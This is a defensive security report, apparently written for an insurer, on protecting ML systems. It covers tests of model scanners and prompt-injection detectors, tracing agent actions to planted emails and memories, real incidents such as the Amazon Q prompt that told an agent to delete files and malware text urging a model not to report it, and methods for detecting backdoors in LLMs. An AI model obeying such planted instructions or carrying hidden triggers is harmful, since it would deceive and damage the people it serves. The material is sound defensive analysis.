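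Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that users uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Of those, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Because ModelShield selected these 41 models, the results don't measure how many malicious models it missed. Fickling's detection rate rose from 2% on the first set to 80% on the second, so one published figure is a poor basis for choosing a scanner.

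Malicious files are rare enough that false alarms would take up most of an analyst's time. The 41 malicious files were among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 2,600. If the insurer downloaded 1,000 similar models and ModelScan raised false alarms at the same rate as in the first test, analysts would have about 63 false alarms to check, and the downloads would contain 0.4 malicious files on average.

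A "Safe" label may also mean that no scanner could read the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files that Hugging Face labeled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. Hugging Face also labeled harmless models "Unsafe" when they contained a common kind of custom layer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports 8,329 models that could run an attacker's code when loaded but that Hugging Face's scanners had not tagged. Those models used an unsafe format but were not necessarily malicious, and the scanners may have improved since. A company can avoid the problem in its own registry by recording "not checked" as a separate result and refusing to load files with that result.

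### Tests of prompt-injection detectors

A prompt-injection detector is usually a small classifier that reads each document or tool output before the model does and drops anything that looks like an injected instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of these detectors on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo (432 injected texts in the test set) and τ-bench (584) simulate agents that use tools, and BIPIA (2,435) contains emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

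The first two columns of figures below show false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, with each detector at its default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each set.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
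|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard caught the most injections on BIPIA and almost none on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used in the test. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts outside any tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing new ones, so training on the attack text didn't help. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs, and it did best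 on both agent benchmarks even though its training data included none of their attacks. A company should therefore test detectors on outputs from its own tools.

False alarms carried over between the two agent benchmarks more reliably than detection did, and they can be absurd. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool output that only confirmed a password change. They also add up when a model reads several texts. The insurer's assistant reads ten passages per question, so if a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it would remove at least one harmless passage from

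1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of questions.

Raising the threshold doesn't always prevent false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text about security, which resembles attack text. Two models trained to find injections flagged 38% and 47% of it, and about a third of these false alarms scored above 0.9. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% but caught far fewer attacks. The same family of detectors flagged almost none of Liu's harmless tool outputs, so the insurer's security staff would probably get more false alarms than its claims handlers.

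Attacks that detectors miss succeed about as often as those they catch. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), 39 to 44% of the attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded against the target models, compared with 37 to 46% of those they caught. Whether an attack is detected depends more on its wording than on its strength. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test for agents that browse the web, found that text-based detectors generally did well on attacks containing explicit instructions, but results varied widely between attacks. The false procedure in the planted email may contain no instruction at all, in which case a detector that looks for instructions would miss it.

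Liu reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2025 that published defenses that had held up against fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. Liu's tests a year later also used fixed attacks, so they don't show how well the detectors would work against attackers who adapt. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds and recommends using detectors as a filter alongside limits on what the agent can do.

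### Linking actions to their sources

Filters will miss some attacks, so the insurer also needs to detect them from their effects. It can start with the inventory's records of artifact versions and passage sources. MITRE also recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, recording the source of each update to saved memory, and keeping earlier versions of that memory.

The next step is to link each tool call to everything that could have influenced it. Let C(a) be the items in the model's input when it makes call a, including passages, earlier messages, memory notes, tool definitions and tool outputs. The possible origins of the call are

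O(a) = the union of O(i) for every item i in C(a).

For a document, O(i) is the document itself. For a memory note, it is everything that was in the input when the assistant saved the note. A delayed instruction therefore stays linked to the document that contained it, even if the model acts on it weeks later in another conversation.

The rule lists too many sources rather than too few. If the assistant saves five notes, each from a conversation with ten passages, those notes can add 50 possible sources to every later call. Most of these will be irrelevant, so analysts will need to see the outside sources first.

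Alerts should respond to combinations of events, because each event is common by itself. Suppose the assistant answers 5,000 questions a day and opens 200 tickets, 60 of them with outside mail in its input. Checking those 60 at five minutes each takes five hours. An alert that also requires the employee to have asked about general procedure without naming a claim might fire three times a day and take 15 minutes to check. That rule would catch the ticket of 20 April but miss an email that affects only questions about its own claim, so the insurer might also check a random sample of the other 57 tickets.

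The company can test the whole procedure with harmless planted records. A tester sends a marked message about a fictional project to the claims mailbox, waits for the indexing program, and asks the assistant about the project. An analyst who doesn't know the source then tries to trace the answer back to the message. The tester should repeat this for shared folders, memory and tool outputs, and ask some of the questions weeks later, since a log may expire by then. Testing the alert also requires a harmless action, such as opening a ticket in a test queue. MITRE advises removing test data and persistent instructions after an exercise.

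Such tests can expose gaps that no single log shows. If each of the four links from ticket to sender is present 95% of the time, independently, an analyst can complete the chain in only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of cases. A few successes prove little, however. If analysts trace all 20 planted records, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Privacy and storage costs

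The identifiers take up very little space. At one kilobyte per question, 5,000 questions a day produce 5 megabytes, or less than 2 gigabytes a year. Keeping the full text of ten 300-word passages would add roughly 18 kilobytes per question, or 90 megabytes a day and 33 gigabytes a year. The insurer could store either amount, but an agent that reads long files all day would produce far more.

The larger drawback of joining logs is the loss of privacy. Separate logs might show that an employee used the assistant at 10:14 and that somebody opened a medical claim. The joined log shows which employee asked about whose illness. An intruder who reached it could look up the company's most sensitive questions, and managers could use it to watch their staff.

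The insurer can store the logs separately and join them only for an alert or an investigation, with a second person's approval. Automatic alerts can work from source types, tool names and a yes-or-no field for a named claim, without the full text. If the insurer deletes the text of questions and answers after 30 days, an analyst could still trace an attack discovered later to its source, but couldn't repeat the original question to test the cause.

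### Log deletion and disguised processes

On a conventional host, an intruder may delete log entries or give a malicious process the name of a familiar one. If the host also sends its log to a central server, a defender can find the deleted entries by comparing the two copies. The disguised process may have the wrong file hash or start from the wrong folder. In the storm-claim attack, every record is true and every program is genuine, so the defender has to look for evidence in how the records fit together.

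An attacker on the ML subsystem can still use older methods of hiding. Among other behaviors, Ali and Case look for log tampering and code injection in model files, and map both to ATT&CK. Servers that load models therefore still need endpoint monitoring. Deleting a single index record would also break the chain from the ticket to the email, so each log needs a copy that neither the assistant's account nor the server's administrators can alter.

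Attackers can also edit or delete a user's conversations with an assistant to cover their tracks, according to MITRE. To do this, they need the user's access token or direct access to the chat window. Some chat programs load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so a message that an attacker adds later may never appear on the screen. If the claims handler says she never asked for a ticket, her chat window can't prove or disprove it, so the analyst should check the model log on the server.

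## What real attacks show about the three stages

A defender with a small team needs to know what attackers have done to real ML subsystems, as well as what laboratory tests show they could do. Public reports of real attacks are scarce, and they overrepresent attacks that left behind a large bill, a slow server or a suspicious file.

### Counting techniques by maturity

MITRE ATLAS (2026), in release 2026.07, gives each technique a maturity label. These are the totals for the three stages, without sub-techniques:

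| Tactic | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Persistence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Defense evasion | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |

Changing an agent's settings counts under both persistence and defense evasion, so the table covers 31 different techniques, of which 12 are realized.

MITRE's counts of realized techniques don't show that defense evasion is the most common of the three stages. MITRE calls a technique realized after one real incident, and more incidents don't change the count. Active scanning, which almost every internet-facing server experiences daily, counts as one technique, the same as damaging a model file to confuse a scanner. The totals also depend on how finely MITRE divides its entries.

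A technique can count as realized even if it failed. One ATLAS case concerns Skynet, a malware sample whose author hid text in the program to persuade a language model not to report it. According to ATLAS, the text failed against every model that the security company Check Point tested. The malware also printed the files it collected but did not manage to send them anywhere.

Labels can also be out of date. The entry on phishing with deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people) labels the sub-technique only "feasible", although it cites a fraud with a reported loss of $25 million.

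Two of the three persistence techniques rated as realized, manipulating a model and poisoning an agent's tools, have that rating because of malicious code. Ordinary security tools are better at finding malicious code than other kinds of foothold.

The third is training data poisoning. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, is a well-known early example of users corrupting a system through its normal inputs, without breaking in. Microsoft took it offline within a day of its launch in 2016, after users taught it to repeat abuse.

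### The Azure exercise

Microsoft's red team, employees authorized to attack the company's own systems, tried to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The exercise, which ATLAS includes as a case study, combined an ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model.

| Step | What the team did | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Conventional research |
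| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Conventional |
| 3 | Found the model file and its training data | Conventional search |
| 4 | Copied both out of the network | Conventional |
| 5 | Used the copy to prepare inputs that the model would misjudge | Attack on the model, offline |
| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed interface | Conventional access |
| 7 | Tested the inputs on the live model | Attack on the model |
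| 8 | Sent the inputs again to disrupt the service | Attack on the model |

Five of the eight steps were conventional. The defenders' best opportunity came at steps 3 and 4, when the team read and copied files that few people needed. They couldn't observe step 5 because the team carried it out on its own copy. By step 7 the team had inputs that were likely to work, so it didn't need the long series of trial queries that a query detector is built to flag.

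The exercise shows little about persistence, since the team had no need to keep its access. It also doesn't test defense evasion in the sense of hiding from investigators, because the team fooled the model to disrupt a service, which ATLAS counts as impact.

The exercise shows that a stolen login can lead to a successful attack on a model. But the team had been asked to attack a service that used a model, so the exercise isn't evidence of how often criminals would choose that route.

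### Stolen keys for AI services

Criminals can profit from a company's AI account simply by using it and leaving the company to pay. The cloud security company Sysdig described such a case in May 2024 and called the practice LLMjacking. The intruders exploited a flaw in Laravel, a web framework, to steal cloud keys from the server. The flaw had been public since 2021.

Sysdig observed the intruders checking which language models the keys could access. MITRE ATLAS lists ten AI services that a tool for this purpose can check, including Anthropic, OpenAI and several cloud platforms. The intruders also checked whether the victim's account recorded prompts. This is discovery that supports defense evasion, because without prompt logs the victim can't see what a thief does with the model.

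Most news reports repeated an estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, which assumed that an intruder would run an expensive model at the account's limits all day. The checks themselves cost the victim almost nothing, so they would not have triggered a spending alarm.

Sysdig inferred that the intruders wanted to sell access to others, and later evidence makes this more plausible. Microsoft sued members of a group that it accused of using customers' exposed keys and reselling the access, and MITRE ATLAS now rates the use of such resale services as realized. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes abuse harder to notice.

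The intruders in this case did not have to alter or fool a model. Their access depended on the key, and revoking it would have ended that access. Until the key is revoked, a spending cap limits the damage. At $46,000 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for two and a half days over a weekend could cost $115,000. With a cap of $500 a day, it would cost about $1,250, though the company's own assistant would also stop working once the thief reached the cap.

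### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs requires no password by default, so anyone who can reach it can run code on those machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had designed Ray for closed networks. Vulnerability scanners often didn't report the issue, so a company could install every patch on its list and still be exposed.

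In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had compromised hundreds of Ray clusters in a campaign it named ShadowRay, which went back to at least September 2023. Oligo found cryptocurrency miners on the victims' machines. The machines also held database passwords and keys for outside services, which the intruders could have read.

The same access would have let an intruder change training data or replace a model. Oligo described this as a risk and did not report finding a poisoned model. It also inferred that the affected machines and computing power were worth nearly a billion dollars, but that figure is a poor measure of what their owners lost.

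Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025, when more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though many of them may never have been attacked. The intruders kept their access with scheduled tasks, gave their mining programs names that resembled ordinary system processes, and limited how much of the processor the programs used.

The victims were AI clusters, but the methods are familiar from attacks on conventional hosts, and an analyst with ATT&CK and good endpoint monitoring would have recognized them. Mining is also fairly conspicuous, since even a throttled miner keeps the processors busy. An intruder who came in through the same interface, changed one training file and left would have been much harder to notice.

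### Amazon Q and Postmark

Two cases from 2025 involved tools that developers and agents trusted. The first concerned Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. According to MITRE ATLAS, an outsider obtained an access token with too many permissions from the extension's build settings and used it to add malicious code to the project. The build process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

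The addition contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The damage could have been severe, because the extension had been installed nearly a million times and programmers' machines often hold powerful cloud keys. But Amazon reported in its security bulletin that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running and that nothing changed in customers' systems. According to ATLAS, users who upgraded ran the package. Both accounts can be true if the extension started normally and only the malicious code failed.

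The attacker's motive is uncertain. He told a news site that he wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. That may be true, but after his code failed, he also had good reason to present the failure as a warning.

MITRE ATLAS also rates destroying data through an agent's tools as realized. That rating may rest on the Amazon Q case, an attempted attack in which, according to Amazon, nobody lost any data. If so, a company that reads "realized" as "has caused damage" would overestimate the evidence.

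The second case involved a connector, a small program that lets an agent use an outside service. A developer unaffiliated with the email delivery company Postmark published a connector for its service called postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reported in September 2025 that the first 15 versions were clean. The next version added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

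The code and its effect are well established. How many people it affected is much less certain. Koi started from about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and assumed that each of the resulting organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organizations

300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day.

Automated scanners and copying services also download packages, and one company may download a package many times. If only 2% of the downloads had been in use, the estimate would fall to between 300 and 1,500 emails a day. That would still be serious for the companies involved, but defenders should treat Koi's range as an illustration.

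The two cases needed different defenses. In the Postmark connector, the malicious part was ordinary code that worked whatever the model did. Monitoring outgoing mail might have caught the extra recipient. In Amazon Q, the dangerous part was a paragraph of English, which a scanner for harmful code could easily miss, although a person reviewing the change would have understood it at once.

### How attackers treat the models themselves

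The best-known field study of model evasion also found that attackers used simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying. The detector used machine learning to analyze a page's appearance. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, changed the style of a company's name, or left the name out. The researchers found no sign of the mathematical methods that dominate academic papers.

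The sample is small and comes from a single detector. It also can't include pages that nobody recognized as phishing, and skilled attackers' pages are more likely to go unrecognized. Still, the finding makes sense. Phishers can make a new page in minutes and need only some of their pages to get through, so they have little reason to build a more elaborate attack.

MITRE ATLAS supports the same conclusion four years later. It lists several ways to prepare an input that a model will misjudge. It rates changing the input by hand as "realized", but rates three other methods as only "demonstrated": calculating the change from the model's internals, searching for it through queries, and transferring it from a substitute model. In the Cylance case, researchers also only had to add text from a video game.

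More recently, Microsoft found companies also using a simple method to try to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. These were businesses looking for customers, so the study provides little evidence about criminals, but it does show that people will try to influence a model once the method is easy enough.

Some incidents reported as AI attacks don't involve the victim's models. MITRE ATLAS describes SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's service and then deleted the messages to hide its activity. Another malware program, LAMEHUG, used a language model hosted by Hugging Face to write its commands. The group APT28 delivered it by phishing from a compromised email account. Both attacks would work against a company with no ML subsystem, so they don't help a defender decide how much to spend on protecting training data.

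### Two views of what to protect first

In 2020 Microsoft described ML security as an information security problem, but in the same announcement it called attacks on ML systems inherently different from attacks on corporate networks. Both claims can be true, but they lead to different budgets, and security specialists disagree about which should come first.

People who favor putting ordinary controls first argue that real intruders mostly use stolen keys, exposed servers and compromised software. Access control, patching and supply-chain checks work against all of these, and they protect the rest of the company too. They can also block the access needed for most ways of altering a model. Looking for hypothetical backdoors takes analysts' time away from servers that intruders are scanning today.

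Those who want separate defenses reply that access control limits who may change something, but much of what shapes a model comes from people who are allowed to contribute, such as the insurer's employees and customers. Conventional tools record their contributions as normal work. Laboratory tests have shown that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The lack of known victims is poor evidence of safety if nobody has the tools to find them.

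We can compare the known cases by asking which ordinary security control would have interrupted each attack and what a defense specific to machine learning would have added.

| Case | Ordinary control | What an ML-specific defense would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen AI keys | Patching the website; short-lived keys | Prompt logs showing what a thief asked the model |
| ShadowRay | Closing the job interface to the internet | Hashes showing whether data or models had changed |
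| Amazon Q | A token with fewer permissions; review before release | Review of prompts as carefully as code |
| Postmark connector | An approved publisher; review of each update | Very little |
| Azure exercise | Protecting the account; restricting the model file | A model that is harder to fool with the prepared inputs |

An ordinary security control could have stopped every attack in the table, usually early. The ML-specific defenses mostly help investigators work out afterwards what happened. On the known cases alone, the argument for starting with ordinary controls is clearly stronger than the argument for starting with ML-specific ones.

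Those controls include more than patching. Patching would have helped against the theft of AI keys, but a company running Ray had no simple patch for behavior that the developer considered normal. An automatic update would have delivered both the altered extension and the malicious connector. In each attack, someone trusted a key, a server or a publisher more than necessary.

### Allowing for attacks that nobody reported

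The known cases are a biased sample. Sysdig, Oligo and Koi look for stolen keys, exposed servers and malicious packages, and they sell products that detect them. Ali and Case's scan of public models was also limited, because it could not have found a model with poisoned weights but no malicious code.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the public record contains 20 conventional attacks and one case of poisoning. If victims detect and report half of the conventional attacks and 5% of the poisonings, the true numbers are

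20 / 0.5 = 40 and 1 / 0.05 = 20.

In this invented example, the apparent ratio of 20 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1. If victims report only 1% of poisonings, there were 100 of them, and poisoning is the more common attack. Nobody knows the real reporting rate for poisoning, so the public record can't show that poisoning is rare.

Reported cases can't show how common poisoning is, because nobody can measure what share of attacks gets reported. Any estimate therefore has to rely partly on attackers' incentives. A thief can sell a stolen key the same day, while someone who poisons a fraud classifier has to wait for the next retraining, hope that the poison works, and then still commit the fraud. Most criminals would probably steal the key. A fraud ring that expects to send payments through the same bank for years has more reason to be patient, as does a state that wants influence without being noticed.

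Forecasts are of little help. Microsoft quoted a prediction by the research company Gartner that through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks involving AI would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a model. That implies the other 70% would use different methods. Checking the 30% figure would require counting all cyberattacks involving AI, including undetected ones.

### An order of work for the insurer

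The insurer should begin with controls that would have stopped known attacks. It can replace long-lived keys, cap spending on each AI account, and scan its own addresses for exposed AI servers. It should also approve each agent tool and read the changes before updating it. If it has 12 tools that each update once a month, and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews will take six hours a month.

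Stronger passwords would not protect the claims mailbox or the employees' reports, so the insurer needs to address these at the same time. It can keep claims mail out of answers about procedure and review suspicious "safe" reports. Both measures are worthwhile even if poisoning is rare elsewhere, because anyone with an email address can attempt it.

The insurer should also start keeping records of its data and model versions early, even though they don't prevent attacks. It can patch a server after reading about an attack, but it can't recover last March's training data if it didn't save a copy. At 400 user reports a day and an assumed 50 kilobytes each, a year's copies take up about 7.3 gigabytes. With them, the insurer could at least investigate a suspected poisoning, and incidents that now go unexplained might enter the public record.

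More expensive measures, such as searching a supplier's model for unknown backdoors or training the classifier against adaptive attackers, can usually wait. A bank whose model approves large payments without human review might reasonably adopt them sooner, because a reliable way to evade that model is worth far more to a criminal than a week of free access to a chatbot.

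## Removing an attacker's foothold and checking that it is gone

If the insurer only closed a stolen account and rebuilt its servers, the intruder's false reports, edited documents and saved memories would stay in place. The rebuilt mail server would load the newest classifier from the model registry, and the rebuilt search server would read the shared folders again.

### Limiting permissions and saving evidence

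The insurer should first limit what the subsystem can do. To do so, it can disconnect the ticket tool, stop the assistant from saving memories, and pause the indexing program and the weekly retraining. Retraining is easy to forget because the classifier seems to be working, but each run trains another model on suspect reports. The insurer should also make sure that any agent that may be compromised cannot access new passwords.

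The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the vector database. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and to keep containment reversible. The insurer can follow both by checking what evidence each measure would destroy. It can disconnect a tool immediately because no evidence is lost. Clearing the memory, which CoSAI lists as a containment measure, does destroy evidence, so the insurer has to copy the memory first.

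Analysts should copy the training sets, model files, index, memory, settings, tool definitions and logs, without loading any suspect model file. They should save open conversations before restarting anything, and ask the supplier to suspend automatic deletion. CoSAI also recommends keeping the model's raw outputs, because rerunning the model generally won't reproduce them exactly.

### Dating the first write and tracing its effects

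Suppose that on day 40 a claims handler questions a procedure that her manager never approved. Analysts find that someone used a colleague's account to edit three documents and file 60 reports marking phishing messages as safe. The false reports began on day 0 and the edits on day 12.

Day 0 is the date of the earliest known unauthorized write. If the log began that day, it would not include any earlier writes. Analysts should therefore check how far back each log goes and look for earlier signs of the intruder. The identity log shows his first login on day −2, so the insurer treats everything from then on as suspect.

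Dated copies of the index let analysts find when an altered paragraph entered it without relying on the logs. They can check the middle copy for the paragraph, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Searching forty nightly copies this way takes at most six checks. The method works only if the paragraph stayed in the index after it first appeared.

The next task is to find everything that came from the intruder's writes. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the artifacts that a program or model made using artifact x, the full set of affected artifacts is

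A(x) = {x} ∪ A(y₁) ∪ A(y₂) ∪ …

This rule traces what was produced from a write, whereas the inventory traced which people had write access. CoSAI considers it essential that companies can track which user inputs enter their training datasets. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's questions about the assistant include which sessions were involved, which tools it called, and whether any data left the company.

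If the insurer has kept dated copies and recorded the source of each memory, as recommended earlier, its list might look like this:

| Made from day 0 to day 39 | Number | Known link to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | 16,000 | 60 came from the stolen account |
| Weekly models of days 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38 | 6 | All six learned from at least one false report |
| Nightly document indexes | 40 | The last 28 contain an edited document |
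| Saved memories | 900 | 75 |
| Tickets opened by the assistant | 8,000 | 25 |

The assistant saved 30 of the 75 memories in conversations where it had read an edited document. It saved the other 45 with those memories as part of its input. Deleting the three documents would leave all 75 in place. The remaining 825 memories have no known link to the intrusion, but the intruder may have used a second account that nobody has found.

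Repairs should start with the sources. If the insurer restores an old index but leaves the edited files in the shared folder, the indexing program will add them again the same night.

### Rolling back, retraining or reviewing by hand

The insurer's last classifier from before the first suspicious login dates from day −4. The insurer can use that model, train a new one, or have people make the decisions.

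| Choice | Time needed | What the insurer loses | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling back to day −4 | Under an hour | 44 days of learning about new phishing | Whether the intruder wrote anything before day −4 |
| Retraining from checked reports | Three days to three weeks | Reports that nobody has time to check | Whether reviewers missed false reports |
| Manual review | Starts when reviewers are free | Staff time and prompt delivery of some mail | Reviewers' mistakes, and phishing they never see |

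The benefit of retraining depends entirely on the 16,000 reports from the 40 days, because a model trained only on older reports would have little advantage over the model of day −4. At two minutes each, checking all 16,000 would take 533 hours, or about 15 working days for five people who each review for seven hours a day. If a fifth of the reports mark a message as safe, checking only those 3,200 would take the same team about three days. False reports of phishing are less urgent, because they would mainly cause the filter to block legitimate mail, which is easier to notice.

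The reviewers should approve reports for use, not just remove the ones they recognize as false. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments that altered 1% of the training data. When the defender knew about 80% of the altered examples, retraining without those still left the harm in place. In a training set of 36,000 reports, that would mean finding 288 of 360 altered reports and missing 72. The experiments didn't involve phishing filters, so the same numbers may not apply. The insurer can avoid the problem by leaving out every "safe" report that no reviewer has approved, although clean-label poison would still get through.

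Reviewers can settle disagreements between the model from day −4 and the suspect model from day 38. When the two models agree, the filter blocks or delivers the message accordingly. If they disagree on 1% of the 200,000 messages that arrive each day, reviewers have 2,000 to read, which takes five people a full day at a minute per message. Reading all 200,000 would take 556 hours, or a day's work for about 80 reviewers, even at ten seconds per message. The older model may catch mail that the intruder trained the newer one to accept, and the newer one may recognize recent phishing, but phishing that both models miss still reaches employees.

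The most sensible plan combines all three. The insurer rolls back on day 40, has people settle disagreements between the models, and retrains once other reviewers have checked the "safe" reports. This takes ten reviewers for about three days, and five until the new model is ready.

Restoring the assistant's index from night −3 would remove all three edits, but if employees add or change 500 documents a day, it would also lose more than 20,000 updates. Procedures change rarely, so the insurer could answer procedure questions from the old index and customer questions from current mail, with the ticket tool disconnected. Staff would have to check recent procedures with a manager. CoSAI's playbook suggests deleting or relabeling harmful memory records, and resetting or retraining the agent if the attack changed how it plans. Deleting all 900 notes is safer than deleting 75, and employees would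 lose only preferences that they can enter again.

### Whether a model can unlearn poison

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. It could save a company the cost of retraining a large model. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported that unlearning restored much of a small image classifier's accuracy even when up to half of its training examples had false labels.

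Later tests were less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had already identified all the poison, yet one unlearning method still failed to preserve an image classifier's accuracy when the number of falsely labeled examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Results against backdoors varied greatly by type of attack. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and currently offer limited benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", explains that poison teaches a model an indirect behavior, so the model may still follow the trigger after it stops reproducing the poisoned examples.

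Unlearning may have an advantage over retraining when the company has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that a retrained model can learn the backdoor again from the remaining examples. An unlearning method can instead weaken the parameters that matter most for the known examples, which may also matter for the unknown ones. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method of this kind removed one common type of backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

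The insurer has little reason to try unlearning on its classifier, because it retrains the classifier every week. A company that has fine-tuned a large language model can usually return to the supplier's original model and fine-tune it again on checked data. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary repair when a company can't retrain or start again from the original.

### Comparing a model with its baseline and testing its behavior

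Before relying on the model from day −4, analysts can train it again from the saved reports, code and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). If the new file has the same hash as the archived one, the archive is genuine. Some hardware introduces tiny numerical differences that change the hash, so analysts then have to compare the two models' scores on a fixed set of messages. Either check can succeed even if some of the saved reports were deliberately false.

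Such a baseline is harder to find for the assistant's language model. *ToxScreen* (2026), which compares four methods of bringing out hidden backdoors, argues that defenders can't assume access to an unpoisoned version. It also found that some backdoored models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness and were easier to prompt into ignoring their safety training. Unusual results like these justify a closer look, though a legitimate change in training could also cause them.

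Ordinary accuracy tests can't confirm that a backdoor is gone, because they rarely contain the trigger. The model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) stayed about 88% accurate after poisoning, but agreed with a user's wrong suggestion almost every time a certain phrase came first.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes comparing the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and asking it questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, so every error was a missed backdoor. If half the test cases involved a backdoor, the method missed 15% of them. The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the test.

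Tests of a known attack need repetition too. In its advice on AI incidents, Microsoft warns that a prompt that produces a harmful output today may produce a different one tomorrow. Suppose the planted procedure still affects 7% of relevant answers. Ten independent attempts would all look clean with probability

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

Analysts would need 42 clean attempts to bring this below 5%. They should also vary the questions, because asking one question 42 times tests only one way of reaching the foothold.

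### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

If analysts don't know the trigger, they can try to recover it from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no clean copy of the model. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different output settings. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so the scanner then collects fragments that recur in these outputs.

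Next it places each fragment x before several ordinary questions and calculates, on average,

L(x) = γL₁ + δL₂ + ζL₃,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. L₁ measures how much attention the model gives to the fragment while processing the question, which is low for a trigger because the model handles it almost separately. L₂ measures how unpredictable the output is, which falls when a backdoor forces a particular answer. L₃ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains, which also falls. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest L and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

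| Backdoored models | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure program code | 3 of 3 |
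| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure program code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In the five missed cases, either the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or it did not reach the top ten. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, so the 88% is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find other backdoors.

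Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an interface, works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and should be one defense among several. The last step also needs a suitable measure of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity between answers to detect the fixed sentence and used a code-checking program to detect insecure code. To find a backdoor that opens false tickets, the insurer would need a measure based on tool calls.

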